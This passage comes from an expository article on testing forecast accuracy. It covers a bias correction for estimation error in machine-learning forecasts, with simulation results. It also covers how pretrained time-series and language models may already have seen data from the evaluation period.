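| 0.20 | 0.1600 | 0.672 | 0.6720 |
| 0.22 | 0.1604 | 0.647 | 0.6746 |

Squared error penalizes slight overestimates and underestimates equally, but under the weighted loss, the estimate of 0.22 appears 7% better than the estimate of 0.18. If both models would reach 0.20 with unlimited training data, this difference comes entirely from estimation error. Penalties often push estimates in one direction, so the errors need not average out over time, and a longer evaluation sample can make the false difference more significant.

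The correction in this example adds −8·f·(1−f)·(y−f) to the weighted loss. This term has an expected value of zero when f equals the true probability. When f is close to the true probability, the term cancels the first-order effect of the error in f, leaving only a small second-order effect.

For linear models estimated by the Lasso, the procedure is as follows:

1. Estimate both forecasting models on past data.
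2. For each model, calculate how a small change in the forecast would affect the evaluation loss at each date in the same training window. Use a second Lasso to predict this effect from the model's predictors.
3. At each test date, multiply each model's predicted effect by its forecast error. Add the result for the first model to the loss differential and subtract the result for the second.
4. Divide the average corrected differential by a standard error that allows for correlation over time.

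Without the correction, the test is generally valid only if estimation errors shrink faster than 1/√P. The correction relaxes this requirement, so that the errors in the forecasts and in the correction itself only have to shrink faster than 1/P^(1/4). The researcher can re-estimate the models at every test date, but the theory requires a gap between the training data and the forecasts. It also requires the corrected differential to have positive variance.

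Quaini tested the method on simulated Lasso forecasts that were equally accurate in the population. The models used all the training data, but the researcher scored them only in one state of the economy. With 1,000 test dates and a nominal level of 5%, the tests rejected equal accuracy at these rates, depending on whether there were 32, 128 or 256 coefficients:

| Training observations | Without correction | With correction |
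|---|---|---|
| 500 | 54.9–80.5% | 9.9–13.2% |
| 1,000 | 33.9–53.6% | 7.2–8.6% |
| 2,000 | 20.9–31.8% | 5.6–6.4% |

Bootstrapping the uncorrected losses barely helped, because it does not remove the bias from estimation. With 1,000 training observations, the bootstrapped test still rejected 30.8% to 48.7% of the time. For neural networks trained on 4,000 observations, the correction reduced the rejection rate from 14.7% to 7.8%.

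The correction can also reduce power. In one neural-network design, after adjusting both tests to the same size, the corrected test detected a real difference 17.8% of the time and the uncorrected test 30.5%. But in one Lasso design, the correction raised power from 1.2% to 8.4%. Quaini presents no application to real data, so it is unclear how often the correction would change published conclusions.

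Barendse and Cheng (2026), in *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning*, use a similar correction for investment portfolios. The Sharpe ratio is a portfolio's average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that return. They applied their method to a well-known set of stock return predictors. The largest gains from buying the shares with the highest forecasts and selling short those with the lowest remained significant. No strategy that varied its exposure to the whole market significantly beat a benchmark, with or without the correction. The correction changed the estimated ratios little but sometimes made the confidence intervals substantially wider or narrower.

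The October 2025 study used the pinball loss for both training and evaluation, but it added a penalty only in training, so the two objectives still differed. The pinball loss also has a kink at zero, so it does not meet Escanciano and Parra's smoothness conditions.

### Models that have already seen the evaluation period

Developers train pretrained forecasting models, such as Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM, once on large collections of time series, and users apply them to new series without further estimation. Even if a researcher gives such a model only the data up to January 1980, its weights may already reflect later data. In that case, the initial estimation share limits the model's input but doesn't ensure that the test data are new to the model.

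Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the data behind 22 models and found that only 6% of 401 datasets had never appeared in any model's training data. Even a series absent from the training data can give an unreliable test if the model was trained on related series from the same period. They trained small models on seven stock indices and some unrelated series, leaving out the S&P 500. Models whose index data ended in December 2020 rather than December 2019 had about 12% lower average error in forecasting the S&P 500 during the early 2020 crash. After 1 May, the two sets of models were almost equally accurate.

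The advantage is not always large. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, compared Chronos's forecasts for rain gauges in its training data with those for nearby gauges outside it. They estimated that exposure to the exact records improved Chronos's score by at most 5% to 6%, though the study could reliably detect only an effect of 11.5% or more. When they added copies of series to the training data, TimesFM began to memorise them after about 10 exposures, while one Moirai model showed no sign of memorisation after 320. Results for rainfall may not apply to macroeconomic data, where a single crisis affects many series at once.

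Language models raise the same concern because their training text describes past events. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) reports that a measure of recall was clearly positive for the years covered by one model's training data and about zero the year after. Telling a model to ignore later information may not be enough. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) proposes changing the current date in the prompt while keeping the information cutoff the same, which should not change the forecasts if the model uses only information from before the cutoff.

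A stricter solution is to train a separate model for each cutoff date. *DatedGPT* (2026) does this for language models, with annual cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. This approach is expensive and has so far produced only fairly small models. Meyer and colleagues recommend testing only on data from after the latest training date of any model in the comparison. A monthly series then adds only 12 observations a year, and the new period may be easier or harder to forecast for unrelated reasons. In the rainfall study, the gauges' records from after Chronos's release were easier to predict than older ones, even though Chronos could not have been trained on them.
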